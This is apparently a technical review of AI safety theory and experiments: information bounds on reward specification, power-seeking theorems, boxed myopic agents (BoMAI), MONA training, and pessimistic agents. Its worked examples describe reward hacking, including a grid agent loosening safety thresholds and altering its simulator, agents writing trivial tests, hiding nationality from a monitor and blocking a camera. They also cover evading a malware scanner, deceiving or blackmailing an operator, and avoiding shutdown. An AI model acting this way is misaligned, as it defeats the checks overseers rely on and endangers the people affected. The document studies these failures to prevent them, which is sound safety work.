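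Marklund and colleagues compare two kinds of ignorance. The contemporary value, V₀, is the best expected true reward of any policy chosen without information about the world or about r*. Their example is a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network, which falls over and lies there, useless but doing little damage. The primordial value, V̄, is the best that a fully capable agent achieves when its reward function contains no information about r*. If that function were a random network that scores camera images, a superintelligent robot would rearrange the world into whatever scored highest, and the result might look nothing like today's world. They expect V̄ to be close to 0 and V₀ to be well above it.

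A catastrophe is an expected true reward below a threshold V†, which lies between V̄ + σ̄/2 and V₀. Here σ̄ is the standard deviation of the true reward when the agent maximises the best uninformed objective. Closeness to harm is therefore an expected value in this work, and "catastrophe" covers a wide range of outcomes. If V† is set at V₀, even a result slightly worse than a useless robot's would count.

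Marklund and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that runs an energy grid's software. Its proxy reward depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, triggered when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds to prevent the shutdowns, then alters the simulator so that the code still passes. This puts the grid at risk of a catastrophic blackout. Marklund and colleagues agree that a designer can patch any single failure, including this one, but they think there are too many possible failures to list.

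### The bound and a toy proof

Theorem 1 states that if the agent's expected true reward is at least V†, then

I(r*; r̂) ≥ d(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2) / α

The left side is the mutual information between the two rewards, which is the number of bits the proxy carries about the true reward. A designer who sends the agent a message of fixed length needs at least that many bits. The numerator is the KL divergence between two biased coins:

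d(p ‖ q) = p · log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) · log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The denominator α is the highest expected attainability of any outcome. An outcome's attainability is the highest probability with which an agent that knows the world can bring it about, and its expected attainability is the average of this probability over all the worlds the designer considers possible.

Marklund and colleagues explain the theorem with a toy world, to which this report adds numbers. Each outcome is either safe, with a true reward of 1, or unsafe, with a true reward of 0. Each has a 0.01 probability of being safe, independently of the others. The outcomes are divided at random into a million groups, only one of which will be attainable. The designer has to write the proxy before anyone knows which one. The agent then learns which group is attainable and brings about the outcome in it with the highest proxy score.

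For the agent to be safe half the time, the top-scoring outcomes of the million groups must be safe half the time on average. With a proxy that contains no information, they would be safe 1% of the time. Raising this to 50% takes at least d(0.5 ‖ 0.01), or 2.33 bits, per group. Information about one group is no help with another, so the total is 2.33 million bits, or about 290 kilobytes. The designer can't save bits by concentrating on some of the groups. Making half of them perfectly safe would take 6.64 bits for each of those, an average of 3.32 over all the groups.

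The model matches policies to attainable outcomes in a way that favours safe outcomes. A policy picked blindly might therefore be safe 60% of the time, while a capable agent given an objective picked blindly is safe 1% of the time.

The general proof replaces the groups with the proxy's ranking of all outcomes. If α is one in a million, the agent can secure any given outcome, including its favourite, with an average probability of at most one in a million. At best, its results depend on about the first million outcomes in the ranking, so the proxy must contain enough information to put good outcomes there. The general formula replaces the example's 0.01 with V̄ + σ̄/2, where the σ̄/2 term is needed because true rewards can be negative. If every outcome is worth 0 or 1, setting V̄ + σ̄/2 to 0.01 means that only about one outcome in 2,700 is safe.

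The inequality also gives the highest expected true reward that a proxy with a given amount of information allows. With the same α and uninformed level, the limits are:

| Information in the proxy | Highest possible expected true reward |
|---|---|
| None | 0.01 |
| 100,000 bits | 0.07 |
| 1 million bits | 0.28 |
| 2.33 million bits | 0.50 |
| 5.5 million bits | 0.90 |

This is a lower bound on harm, meaning a shortfall that remains however cleverly the designer builds the proxy. It applies to the average over all the true rewards and worlds the designer considers possible, so a particular designer could get lucky and have a smaller shortfall.

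### From kilobytes to "prohibitive"

A text of 290 kilobytes has roughly 50,000 words. If the designer conveyed that much information only by choosing between pairs of outcomes, they would need at least 2.3 million choices, because each choice supplies at most one bit. That would be laborious but possible. Marklund and colleagues call the requirement prohibitive because they have much larger amounts of information in mind. For the coding agent, they suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes. Since any given outcome is unlikely to be attainable, the designer would also need a contingency plan listing perhaps millions or billions of outcomes.

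The next table keeps V† at 0.5 and changes the other two quantities.

| Uninformed level, V̄ + σ̄/2 | Highest expected attainability | Minimum information |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | one in a thousand | 291 bytes |
| 0.01 | one in a million | 291 kilobytes |
| 0.01 | one in a billion | 291 megabytes |
| 0.000001 | one in a million | 1.1 megabytes |
| 2 to the power of −16 trillion | one in a million | 1 million terabytes |

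Making outcomes a thousand times harder to attain makes the bound a thousand times larger, but the uninformed level affects the bound only through its logarithm. A bound of terabytes per outcome therefore requires the absurd-looking number in the last row.

The numerator depends on how rare safe outcomes are, not on the length of an outcome's description. If one outcome in a hundred is safe, 6.6 bits are enough to pick out a safe one, however long its full description is. Marklund and colleagues derive this relationship, but in their coding example they use the size of the whole description.

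The absurd number has some justification. Almost every possible terabyte of log data is random noise, and the fraction that records a working power grid probably shrinks exponentially as the log gets longer. But a designer can exclude noise with a short rule. The theorem doesn't allow for such rules because it assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent.

The figure of "millions or billions" is also a guess. The bound depends on the most attainable outcome, so a single outcome that the agent could nearly always bring about would reduce the bound to two or three bits. Switching itself off is not a single outcome in this model, because the world can continue in countless ways afterward and each of them is a separate outcome.

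### When similar outcomes have similar value

Theorem 2 relaxes the independence assumption by dividing the outcomes into known cells. All outcomes in a cell share one true reward, and the rewards of different cells are independent. The bound stays the same except that α is now the highest expected attainability of any cell, meaning the probability that the agent can reach an outcome in it.

Marklund and colleagues expect larger cells to lower the bound only a little, even though larger cells should be easier to reach. They consider a world without chance, where each outcome is either attainable or not, and suppose that similar outcomes tend to be attainable together. In the extreme case, an agent that can't reach one outcome in a cell can't reach any of them, so the cell is no easier to reach than any single outcome in it.

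This argument seems weak for the power grid. A log that is correct to the millisecond is almost never attainable, but the agent can nearly always produce some log in which the lights stay on. If all such logs formed a cell with an attainability of 0.5, the bound would be less than five bits. But the lights also stay on for a while after the agent disables the safety shutdowns, so the outcomes in that cell differ in value. The cells have to be narrow enough to contain no hidden disasters. Whether this requirement is prohibitive depends on how attainable such cells are, which is an empirical question.

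The true reward might also have a pattern that cells don't capture. If 1,000 bits could describe everything people want, no proxy could carry more than 1,000 bits of information about it, and an exact copy would be safe. The theorem excludes this case by assuming independent rewards, so its conclusion that safety needs a long description assumes that human preferences have no short description. Marklund and colleagues leave more realistic kinds of generalisation to future work.

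### Objectives and agents outside the theorem

How much a designer must specify depends heavily on how the agent breaks ties. Suppose a designer gives every outcome the same proxy reward. This proxy contains no information, and every policy scores equally well. If the agent then did nothing, it would achieve about the contemporary value, and the designer would have a safe agent for zero bits. Marklund and colleagues avoid this result by having the agent break ties between outcomes without regard to the policies that lead to them, so it brings about an arbitrary outcome. Their rule is consistent with an objective that judges only outcomes. The example also shows how much safety a designer could get from one preference about actions, such as "when in doubt, do nothing".

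Impact penalties express preferences of this kind. The theorem covers only a proxy that assigns fixed values to outcomes before the agent learns about the world. It doesn't cover attainable utility preservation, which scores an action by comparing it with inaction in the agent's actual surroundings, or quantilizers, which don't maximise. The bound therefore doesn't count against either method, though this doesn't make them safe.

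Theorem 1 also requires near-perfect optimisation. It assumes the agent knows the world exactly and finds the best policy, and it doesn't cover an agent that gets only 90% of the way to that policy. Marklund and colleagues note that companies often train AI systems for a limited time and then deploy them with their parameters frozen. Such a system isn't explicitly maximising anything when people use it, although it may behave as if it were. They call it an open problem to find the conditions under which frozen systems are safe.

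### Goldilocks' Law

Theorem 3 concerns agents with limited optimisation. The agent starts from P₀, which picks at random among the best uninformed policies, and chooses the distribution P over policies that maximises

λ · (expected proxy reward) − KL(P ‖ P₀)

This has the same form as the KL penalty in language-model training, with uninformed behaviour as the reference. At λ = 0 the agent achieves the contemporary value. The agent never uses a policy that P₀ leaves out, because that would make the KL divergence infinite. As λ grows, its proxy reward therefore approaches the maximum available among the best uninformed policies. If all policies look equally good to somebody without information, as Marklund and colleagues expect they often will, this maximum equals the proxy reward of the perfect optimiser in Theorem 1. Otherwise it may be lower.

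The theorem says that for any information budget above zero, however small, there is a proxy within that budget and a λ above zero with which the agent does better than V₀. It needs finitely many policies and outcomes, and some chance that the uninformed policies differ in how good they really are. For the proof, Marklund and colleagues use a proxy that is mostly noise:

r̂ = η · r* + noise

where η is a small positive number. As λ rises from 0, the expected true reward initially grows at a rate of η times the average variance in true value among the uninformed policies. This rate is positive, so a small enough push in the direction of the proxy helps. They call the result Goldilocks' Law, since too much optimisation is catastrophic and none is useless.

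The improvement may be tiny. Suppose there are two uninformed policies, one worth 0.4 and the other 0.6, and the agent doesn't know which is which. The contemporary value is 0.5. With η at 0.1 and noise with a standard deviation of 1 on each outcome, the proxy carries about 0.00014 bits, and the best λ adds only about 0.001 to the expected reward.

The theorem doesn't specify which λ to use. It guarantees that some suitable proxy exists, but not that a given proxy is suitable. The designer is in the same position as somebody who raises TurnTrout's R until the agent does something useful, but has no estimate of where the catastrophes begin.

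### Limiting the agent or asking it to check

One of the two remedies Marklund and colleagues suggest is to constrain the agent's capabilities, either by keeping it close to a base policy or by stopping its training early. They interpret both methods as limits on how much the agent learns about the world. Both also limit how useful the agent can be.

The other option is to keep updating the proxy while the agent works. The designer can give feedback, the agent can ask about outcomes it is unsure of, and it may learn what people want by observing its surroundings. In the toy world, an agent that first learns which group is attainable, and only then asks for guidance, needs information about one group instead of a million. The minimum information required falls from 2.33 million bits to 2.33 bits.

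Most of the difficulty in Theorem 1 therefore comes from having to specify everything in advance. But having the agent ask a person about its plan works only if the person can judge the plan, the agent describes it honestly, and the agent asks before doing anything irreversible. Marklund and colleagues don't prove when continual updating prevents catastrophe, and list this as another open question.

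### Why optimal policies tend to keep their options open

An older group of theorems describes what a capable agent would do with an arbitrary objective. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define power in a Markov decision process as the ability to achieve a range of goals:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V*(s, γ) is the largest total discounted reward the agent can collect from state s under reward function R, and the average is over a distribution of reward functions. The formula leaves out R(s), the reward for the starting state, because the agent has no control over where it starts. If every state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, a dead end, where the agent must stay forever, has a POWER of 1/2. Under the same assumption, a state where the agent can stay forever or move to one dead end has a POWER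 of 2/3, the average value of the larger of two such numbers.

The main results compare reward functions by shuffling which states get which rewards. Suppose an agent that cares about its long-run average reward can end up in one of three permanent states, which are shutdown, A and B. There are six ways to assign the rewards 1, 2 and 3 to these states. Shutdown gets the highest reward in two of them, and the agent avoids shutdown in the other four. With 1,000 alternatives to shutdown and a different reward for each state, the agent prefers shutdown in one assignment out of 1,001. Turner and colleagues prove more general versions, in which the agent tends to favour the larger of two similar sets of long-run options. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, most reward functions give an agent of this kind a reason not to die immediately, though few of them resemble the game's own score.

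"Tends to" refers to this count of shuffled reward functions. Turner and colleagues say that people may be more likely to specify some of these functions than others, and that designers usually try to choose good ones. In one of their examples, an action leads to a state with more POWER (3/4 against 2/3) but is the best choice for only a third of reward functions, so seeking power can be the wrong choice for most of them.

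Turner and colleagues write that their results don't prove that superintelligent AI will seek power. The theorems cover optimal policies in finite worlds that the agent can see completely, and irregular randomness can break the symmetry they depend on. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) relaxes the optimality condition by extending a result about POWER-seeking to policies within a fixed margin of optimal.

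### Thorstad's criticism

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) argues that these theorems fall far short of showing a danger to humanity. He separates the claim that power would help with many goals from the claim that agents will pursue power to a catastrophic degree. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The theorem about shutdown doesn't show that an agent lacks such concerns. He also objects that the theorems assume almost nothing about designers. If most shuffled versions of a good reward function are bad, that shows only that designers should use some judgment.

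Turner and colleagues partly anticipated the second objection, replying that even a designer who is trying may find it hard to specify a reward function that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. This is plausible, but their theorems don't show how hard it is. In an online discussion, Elstner says the results are about selection from a collection of possible agents, not about any particular trained agent, though he thinks later work by Krakovna comes closer to addressing trained agents.

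In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) accepts that designers will misspecify rewards to some degree, but sees no reason to expect the errors to grow into catastrophe. He told the language model GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would give everybody tumours to speed up research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is decent evidence that a language model can recognise what a badly worded goal leaves out, but much weaker evidence about what an agent would do after heavy training on a proxy reward, because describing the right action is easier than reliably choosing it.

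Nobody appears to have published a reply to Marklund and colleagues, but Thorstad's argument suggests one. Their Theorem 1 gives what he says is missing, a reason for ordinary errors in an objective to become catastrophic as the agent becomes more capable, but it assumes that knowing the value of one outcome, or one cell of outcomes, doesn't help in judging another. A model that has learned from vast amounts of human writing seems to generalise about what people value, and that writing may supply far more than 290 kilobytes of relevant information. It is not known whether such a model generalises well enough to judge the strange outcomes that a very capable agent would search through, and neither side has tested this.

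The two kinds of theorem also measure different things. Marklund and colleagues quantify expected true reward, which gives a bound on harm if their assumptions hold. POWER measures only how well the agent can achieve goals, not what other people lose, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that they don't yet formally understand when seeking POWER disempowers others. Counting the reward functions under which an agent seeks power doesn't measure harm either, since the agent could avoid shutdown under 1,000 of 1,001 and do no damage under any of them, or seek power under only one and destroy everything.

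## Limiting how far ahead an agent plans

Gathering resources or power usually costs an agent something now and pays off later. An agent that gives little weight to later rewards therefore has less reason to do it, whatever its goal. Suppose an agent can earn 1 per step forever, or spend 10 steps preparing, during which it earns nothing, and then earn 2 per step forever. With a discount factor of γ, the two plans are worth

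1/(1 − γ) and 2γ¹⁰/(1 − γ)

so the agent prepares only if γ¹⁰ is above 1/2, which requires a γ above about 0.933. Researchers call 1/(1 − γ) the effective horizon, because the whole discounted future is worth that many steps at full value. When γ is 0.933, it is about 15 steps.

A designer can instead use a fixed horizon, which counts every reward up to a set step in full and ignores the rest. With a horizon of T steps, the plans are worth T and 2(T − 10), so preparing is worth more only if T is above 20. The thresholds change when preparation brings a larger gain.

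| Reward per step after preparing | Discount factor above which preparing pays | Effective horizon at that point | Shortest fixed horizon at which preparing pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.933 | 14.9 steps | 21 steps |
| 10 | 0.794 | 4.9 steps | 12 steps |
| 1,000 | 0.501 | 2.0 steps | 11 steps |
| 1,000,000 | 0.251 | 1.3 steps | 11 steps |

Discounting shrinks distant rewards but never to zero, so a large enough reward can influence even a very short-sighted agent. An agent with a fixed horizon of 10 steps ignores all later rewards, so it has no reason to prepare for them, however large they are. Discounting is safer when the reward per step has a maximum, because an agent that already gets half the maximum can at most double its reward.

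### A short-sighted agent in a sealed room

In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) built a strict cut-off into both an agent and its surroundings. They worried that an agent might seize control of its own reward and neutralise anybody who could interfere. Their design, Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI), works in episodes and chooses its actions only to maximise the current episode's reward.

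The computer is in a sealed room with a human operator. The agent prints text on a screen, and the operator enters a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. The operator can press a button to open the door, but this ends the episode before the door opens, and the agent gets a reward of 0 for every remaining step. If the operator doesn't press the button, a time limit ends the episode. The agent can affect the outside world only through the operator, who can't leave until all the episode's rewards are fixed, so nothing that happens outside can raise the reward the agent is working for.

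This argument has a gap, because the agent has to learn how its world works and could learn something false. It might hypothesize that its reward is the number the operator enters, or that its reward is whatever number the computer's memory ends up holding. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, both hypotheses fit all the agent's data. An agent that believed the second might trick the operator into starting an outside process that later changes the memory.

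Cohen and colleagues deal with this by penalising hypotheses for the memory they use during an episode. Each hypothesis is a computer program that predicts observations and rewards. It has L cells of memory during an episode and unlimited memory between episodes. Its initial weight is proportional to βᴸ, where β is between 0 and 1. With β at 0.1, ten extra cells divide the weight by ten billion. A program that treats the outside world as frozen during the episode can leave all its calculations about that world until the episode ends. A program in which outside events affect the current rewards has to simulate those events during the episode, which should take more memory.

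Cohen and colleagues call a hypothesis benign if, under it, an episode's rewards don't depend on any outside event that the agent's actions in that episode caused. An agent that plans with a benign hypothesis has no motive to affect the outside world. By their safety theorem, the probability that BoMAI eventually uses only benign hypotheses approaches 1 as β approaches 0. BoMAI plans with its most probable hypothesis, which, with enough experience, almost certainly becomes and remains very accurate about the results of the agent's behaviour. If β is small enough, this hypothesis probably also uses no more memory than the true one. Cohen and colleagues assume that any hypothesis this accurate either is benign or uses more memory than the true one, so a hypothesis that meets both conditions must be benign.

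The argument needs all of these assumptions:

- The true description of the world is among the agent's hypotheses and has an initial weight above zero.
- Every sufficiently accurate hypothesis that isn't benign uses more memory during an episode than the true one.
- β is small enough, although the theorem doesn't give a value.
- No information leaves the room during an episode.
- Nobody tampers with the computer.
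- The agent really does maximise the current episode's reward under its most probable hypothesis.

A separate theorem shows that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor, who takes over for whole episodes when the agent expects to learn a lot from them. The theorem assumes that the mentor's true behaviour is also among the hypotheses and that the agent's initial uncertainty is finite.

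The assumption about memory is the most questionable. To test it, Cohen and colleagues looked at successful neural-network agents in ten standard simulated tasks and compared the width of each network's widest layer with the number of variables that describe the task. Tasks with more variables tended to have wider networks, from 20 units for a task with two variables to 1,600 for one with 24. But the network for another task with 24 variables had only 400 units, and the people who built these agents had no particular reason to keep them small. Cohen and colleagues present the result only as a sign that researchers can test the assumption, which seems right.

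The room is also difficult to build. Cohen and colleagues' design puts the operator in a glass box inside two concrete boxes, with a near-vacuum in the two gaps between them. If the pressure in either gap rises, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the whole installation, including the operator. The hardest problem is vibration through the solid support that holds up the inner box. They suggest combining noise cancelling with added noise but leave the engineering unsolved.

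Even if every assumption holds, the theorem doesn't establish when the agent becomes safe. Cohen and colleagues expect it to learn early on that an open door means no more reward, well before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there. This is plausible, but they acknowledge that the argument is informal. Pessimistic agents, which plan for the worst credible world, are one attempt to keep the agent safe during this early period. BoMAI is also impossible to run, because it would have to simulate the entire world alongside many alternatives. In a later version of the work, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) hope that its safety features will carry over to agents that can be built.

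### Training one step at a time

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, apply a similar cut-off to the training of ordinary neural networks. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Their target is multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high reward from an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps to work together. Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages such strategies because it credits each action with the rewards that come after it. MONA instead trains the agent to choose the action that maximises

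immediate reward + approval

where approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's future prospects. In practice, the trainer collects complete episodes, cuts them into single steps, adds the approval to each step's reward, and then runs a standard learning algorithm. A reward from step two never affects what the agent learns about step one. The agent can still learn to prepare for the future, but only in ways the overseer recognises as useful.

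Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent that learns to make money by sending ransomware emails. A scanner catches the malicious code, even though nobody anticipated this strategy. With ordinary training, the agent might discover that compressing the code gets it past the scanner and leads to profit later. Under MONA, the agent gets no extra reward for compressing the code unless the overseer thinks it is a good idea. This holds even if the overseer doesn't know what the compression is for.

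They also prove a theorem about control incentives. An agent has a control incentive over a quantity if it could get more reward by controlling it directly. When an ordinary agent acts, it has control incentives over every later state and reward. A MONA agent has them only over the immediate result of its action, the immediate reward and the approval. It therefore still has a reason to mislead the overseer about the present action, but no reason to set up a deception that would increase its reward only later.

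### Three tests

Farquhar and colleagues built three environments in which cheating takes more than one step. In the first two, a Gemini 1.5 Flash language model acts twice per episode, and both training methods use the same rewards.

In the first task, the agent writes ten tests for a programming problem, and another model scores them for correctness but not coverage. The agent then writes code, which earns reward for passing those tests. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent had learned to write one trivial test ten times. For a sorting problem, the test used a list that was already in order, and the code returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent sorted the list. It earned less training reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests that the agents never saw. This pattern held across ten random seeds for each method.

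In the second task, the model summarises a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepts or rejects the loan using only its summary. In the invented data, the correct decision always matches the applicant's nationality but matches their cash flow only 70% of the time. Correct decisions earn a reward of 1 and wrong ones −1, so an agent that ignores nationality can average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, which is about what the MONA agent scored. The ordinary agent scored higher by describing English applicants more negatively than Welsh ones, although the monitor almost never found a mention of nationality. When the experimenters swapped the nationalities and changed nothing else, the ordinary agent's score fell sharply and the MONA agent's did not.

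The third task, Camera Dropbox, takes place on a four-by-four grid, where an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera watches the hole and ends the episode when a box goes in. Each box pushed in adds 1 to the reward and each step subtracts 0.01, so the intended route earns 0.94 if it takes 6 steps. An agent that first blocks the camera with one box can push in both, which earns 1.85 if it takes 15 steps. An agent with a long horizon learned to block the camera, whereas the MONA agent learned to push in a single box. MONA also corrected an agent that had started out always blocking the camera, so it does more than keep agents from discovering the trick.

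These experiments are good evidence that the mechanism works when cheating requires coordination between steps. But the researchers designed the tasks so that cheating would require this, and the language-model episodes had only two steps. They also had to tell the programming model that it was a bad programmer, because otherwise it was too good at the task for training to improve it. In a fourth environment, where two agents bid in a series of auctions, ordinary training never produced stable collusion, so the researchers could not test whether MONA would prevent it.

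### Where the foresight comes from

MONA's safety depends on how the overseer decides what to approve. The approval must not depend on what happens after the action, because the later reward would then influence training again. In one loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues had a separate model that was no longer being trained make a decision from each summary, and used the result as approval. The agent soon learned to influence that model through the tone of its summaries, and nationality affected the decisions again.

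The overseer could decide which actions to approve in several ways. The safest is to approve an action only if it would help the overseer finish the task personally. A less restrictive option is to approve whatever looks useful, assuming that the agent will carry on. The overseer could also consult a prediction market, but in the loan task the traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high reward without mentioning that the agent was cheating. The least restrictive option is to wait for the real outcome, which is the same as ordinary reinforcement learning.

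In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) tested overseers that have to learn what to approve. The first two rows below come from data that Farquhar and colleagues released, and the third is Heath's best result with a learned overseer.

| Training | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Did the intended task |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, ideal overseer | 0% | 99.9% |
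| MONA, learned overseer | 0% | 11.9% |

The result with the learned overseer is weak evidence about safety. That agent trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and Heath points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat. Most of the runs also used a single random seed. The overseer was a pair of classifiers, one for intended behaviour and one for cheating. Training the second requires labelled examples of cheating, whereas much of MONA's appeal is that nobody has to recognise cheating.

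### The cost in performance

An agent that follows only strategies its overseer understands will miss good ones that the overseer doesn't. Farquhar and colleagues cite a move by the Go program AlphaGo in its 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol. The move looked like a mistake to experts but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it, so a MONA agent would have been unlikely to learn it.

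The size of this loss depends on the overseer. If approval equals the future reward that the best possible policy would earn, Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent is itself optimal. If approval equals the future reward that a human expert would earn, the agent does at least as well as the expert. It can do better than an agent that imitates the expert because it picks the best action at every step, even when the expert would not. Both results measure performance by the environment's reward, so they don't guarantee that the agent does what people want.

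A designer can recover some performance by letting the agent count rewards a few steps ahead. In Camera Dropbox, this helped when the approval was inaccurate, but the agent began to block the camera when the horizon was too long. The agent could safely count rewards further ahead when blocking the camera took more boxes. Outside a toy environment, nobody knows how many steps the easiest form of cheating takes, so the designer has to guess cautiously. In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of that time and recommended better monitoring first.

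A step can also be too large. MONA does nothing about cheating that takes only one step, such as code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. Wiping the shared server in the full-disk example may take one command, in which case only the overseer's disapproval can prevent it, not the cut-off. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step too small to do unacceptable damage, but say this may severely constrain very capable agents.

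### Short aims and lasting effects

Because a short horizon limits an agent's aims but not its effects, it can even remove protection that a designer has managed to write into the objective. Suppose deleting a backup leads to a loss of 1,000 when the original file fails 100 days later, and the objective includes this loss. With a discount factor of 0.9 per day, the loss counts today as

1,000 × 0.9¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.027

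so the agent accepts it in exchange for an immediate gain of 0.03. With a fixed horizon of 50 days, the agent ignores the loss completely. The agent doesn't aim at the damage, but this makes no difference to the owner of the file.

BoMAI has the same problem on a larger scale. The operator eventually leaves the room with the agent's answer, but the agent's reward doesn't depend on what the answer does outside. The agent is rewarded for convincing the operator, which requires a correct answer only if the operator can spot a wrong one. Cohen and colleagues think people can fix this kind of deception by trial and error, for example by asking the agent in one episode for the best argument against its proposal from another. That seems reasonable for a mathematical proof, but less so for a drug or a computer program whose faults appear only after many people have used it.

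BoMAI's indifference to the outside world could also make blackmail attractive. It might threaten to cause damage outside unless the operator gives it a high reward, and it would have no reason to withdraw the threat afterwards. Cohen and colleagues reply that the agent could carry out the threat only through the operator, who could prevent this by doing nothing after leaving. Their reply works if the operator knows which actions would carry out the threat, or can avoid acting on anything the agent said.

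MONA can do better here, because an overseer who foresees late harm can disapprove of the action that causes it. The protection then extends as far as the overseer's foresight. Neither method provides an upper bound on harm, since both theorems concern what an agent has a reason to do and not what follows from its actions. (A fixed number of steps does make it easier to verify what can happen within them, but that is a separate use of a short horizon.)

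### Whether short training produces short-sighted agents

BoMAI ignores later episodes because its program explicitly searches for the plan with the highest reward in the current episode. A neural network contains no such instruction. Training makes some behaviour more likely, but the network may generalise in ways the trainer didn't intend. Farquhar and colleagues note that language models learn by predicting one token at a time, yet write coherent paragraphs.

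MONA therefore removes one way that training can produce multi-step cheating, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent won't cheat. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that other training could have given a model a "character" that leads it to pursue long-term strategies anyway. A model that already plans well may still do so after a developer trains it one step at a time.

A short-sighted agent can also begin a long strategy by accident, if the first step looks good by itself. Farquhar and colleagues couldn't prove that a given horizon rules out all longer forms of cheating, or even that a longer horizon always brings more reward. In their counterexample, an agent that looks one step ahead earns a total of 91, while one that looks two steps ahead earns −91 because a tempting second reward leads it to choose the worse path. They argue that cheating by accident is much less dangerous than deliberately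 searching for ways to cheat, since few strategies look good to people at every stage and still end badly. This is probably true for elaborate deceptions, but it is less reassuring for slow damage, such as deleting one old backup after another.

### The value of long tasks

Developers have strong commercial reasons to lengthen horizons. In the example at the start, an agent that never prepares earns 100 over 100 steps, while one that prepares earns 180. Much valuable work also depends on preparation. Someone writing software or doing research may spend weeks on things that are useless until the project is finished. Farquhar and colleagues observe that developers are already training AI systems over longer horizons, which gives the systems more opportunities to tamper with the tools people use to check them.

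An agent doesn't need a long horizon to complete a long task. If an overseer understands why the 10 steps of preparation are useful and approves each one, a MONA agent will prepare and go on to earn the 180. But the overseer has to judge every kind of step well enough to train the agent, which takes more work as tasks get longer and less familiar. A developer can avoid that work by rewarding only the finished product, but this restores the incentive for multi-step cheating.

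## Bounding the probability of harm when the world is uncertain

A short horizon limits what an agent has a reason to do, but putting an upper bound on harm also requires predicting what its actions will cause. An agent seldom knows its surroundings well enough to rely on one prediction. It can instead keep several theories of the world, weigh them by the evidence, and base its decisions on the plausible theory under which harm is most likely.

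Suppose an agent is freeing disk space on many identical machines, each with a folder the agent could delete. The agent has three theories about the folder.

| Theory | Weight | Probability that a deletion does harm |
|---|---|---|
| A: it holds leftovers | 0.70 | 0.001 |
| B: it occasionally holds something useful | 0.29 | 0.01 |
| C: another program usually needs it | 0.01 | 0.9 |

After every observation, the agent updates the weights by Bayes' rule. It multiplies each theory's weight by the probability of the observation under that theory, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. The weighted average of the three harm probabilities is about 1.3%, but this average doesn't show the 1% chance that almost every deletion does damage.

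### An agent that plans for the worst plausible world

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealized agent that judges policies by their worst case rather than their average across theories of the world. At each step, the agent takes theories in order of weight, highest first, until their combined weight exceeds a fraction β of the total. It treats these theories as the plausible worlds and follows the policy whose lowest expected reward in any of them is highest.

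Suppose a harmless deletion earns a reward of 1, a harmful one earns almost 0, and leaving the folder alone earns 0.5. With β at 0.95, theories A and B are enough, since their weights add up to 0.99. The worst expected reward for deleting the folder is 0.99, so the agent deletes it. With β at 0.999, the agent also has to include theory C, which lowers the worst expected reward to about 0.1, so it leaves the folder alone.

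Such an agent would rarely try anything new, because an untested action usually goes badly in at least one plausible world. It therefore has a mentor, a person or policy already known to be safe, who can choose an action for it. To decide whether to ask the mentor, the agent randomly draws one theory of the world and one of the mentor's behaviour, according to their weights, and calculates the score the mentor would earn if both were true. It asks if that score exceeds its own worst-case score by more than a random positive amount. For example, if the mentor would score 0.8, the agent's worst case is 0.5, and the random amount is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 2, the agent asks 15% of the time. It always asks when every policy has a worst-case score of 0.

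Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's own policy eventually does at least about as well as the mentor, and that the probability of the agent asking the mentor approaches 0. The agent can also do better than the mentor. In one example, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between heads and tails, and heads earns twice as much. However pessimistic the agent is, it ends up choosing heads more than half the time.

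Neither result bounds how long the agent takes to catch up. No general limit on its losses before then is possible, because some worlds contain traps from which an agent can't recover.

### Events without a precedent

The safety theorem concerns events that have never happened in the agent's history. Let E be any such event, for example the loss of a shared server. The agent's theories include an alternative to the true one that makes identical predictions until E happens and then predicts a reward of 0 forever. Until E happens, no evidence can distinguish the two, so the ratio of their weights stays fixed. While the alternative remains in the plausible set, any action that causes E has a worst case of 0, so the agent does something else or asks the mentor.

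The probability that the agent ever causes E for the first time is then at most

(1 − β)/w

where w is the twin's initial weight. Nobody has to describe E to the agent, or even be able to recognise it immediately. This is the theorem's main attraction. (A similar twin is what defeats a KL limit toward a Bayesian imitator, but here it makes the agent careful.)

The required pessimism can be extreme. If w is one in a million, keeping the probability below 1% takes a β of at least 0.99999999. Cohen and Hutter point out that letting the mentor make all the choices for a long initial period would raise the weight of the true theory and of its twin. If w rose to 0.005, a β of 0.99995 would be enough.

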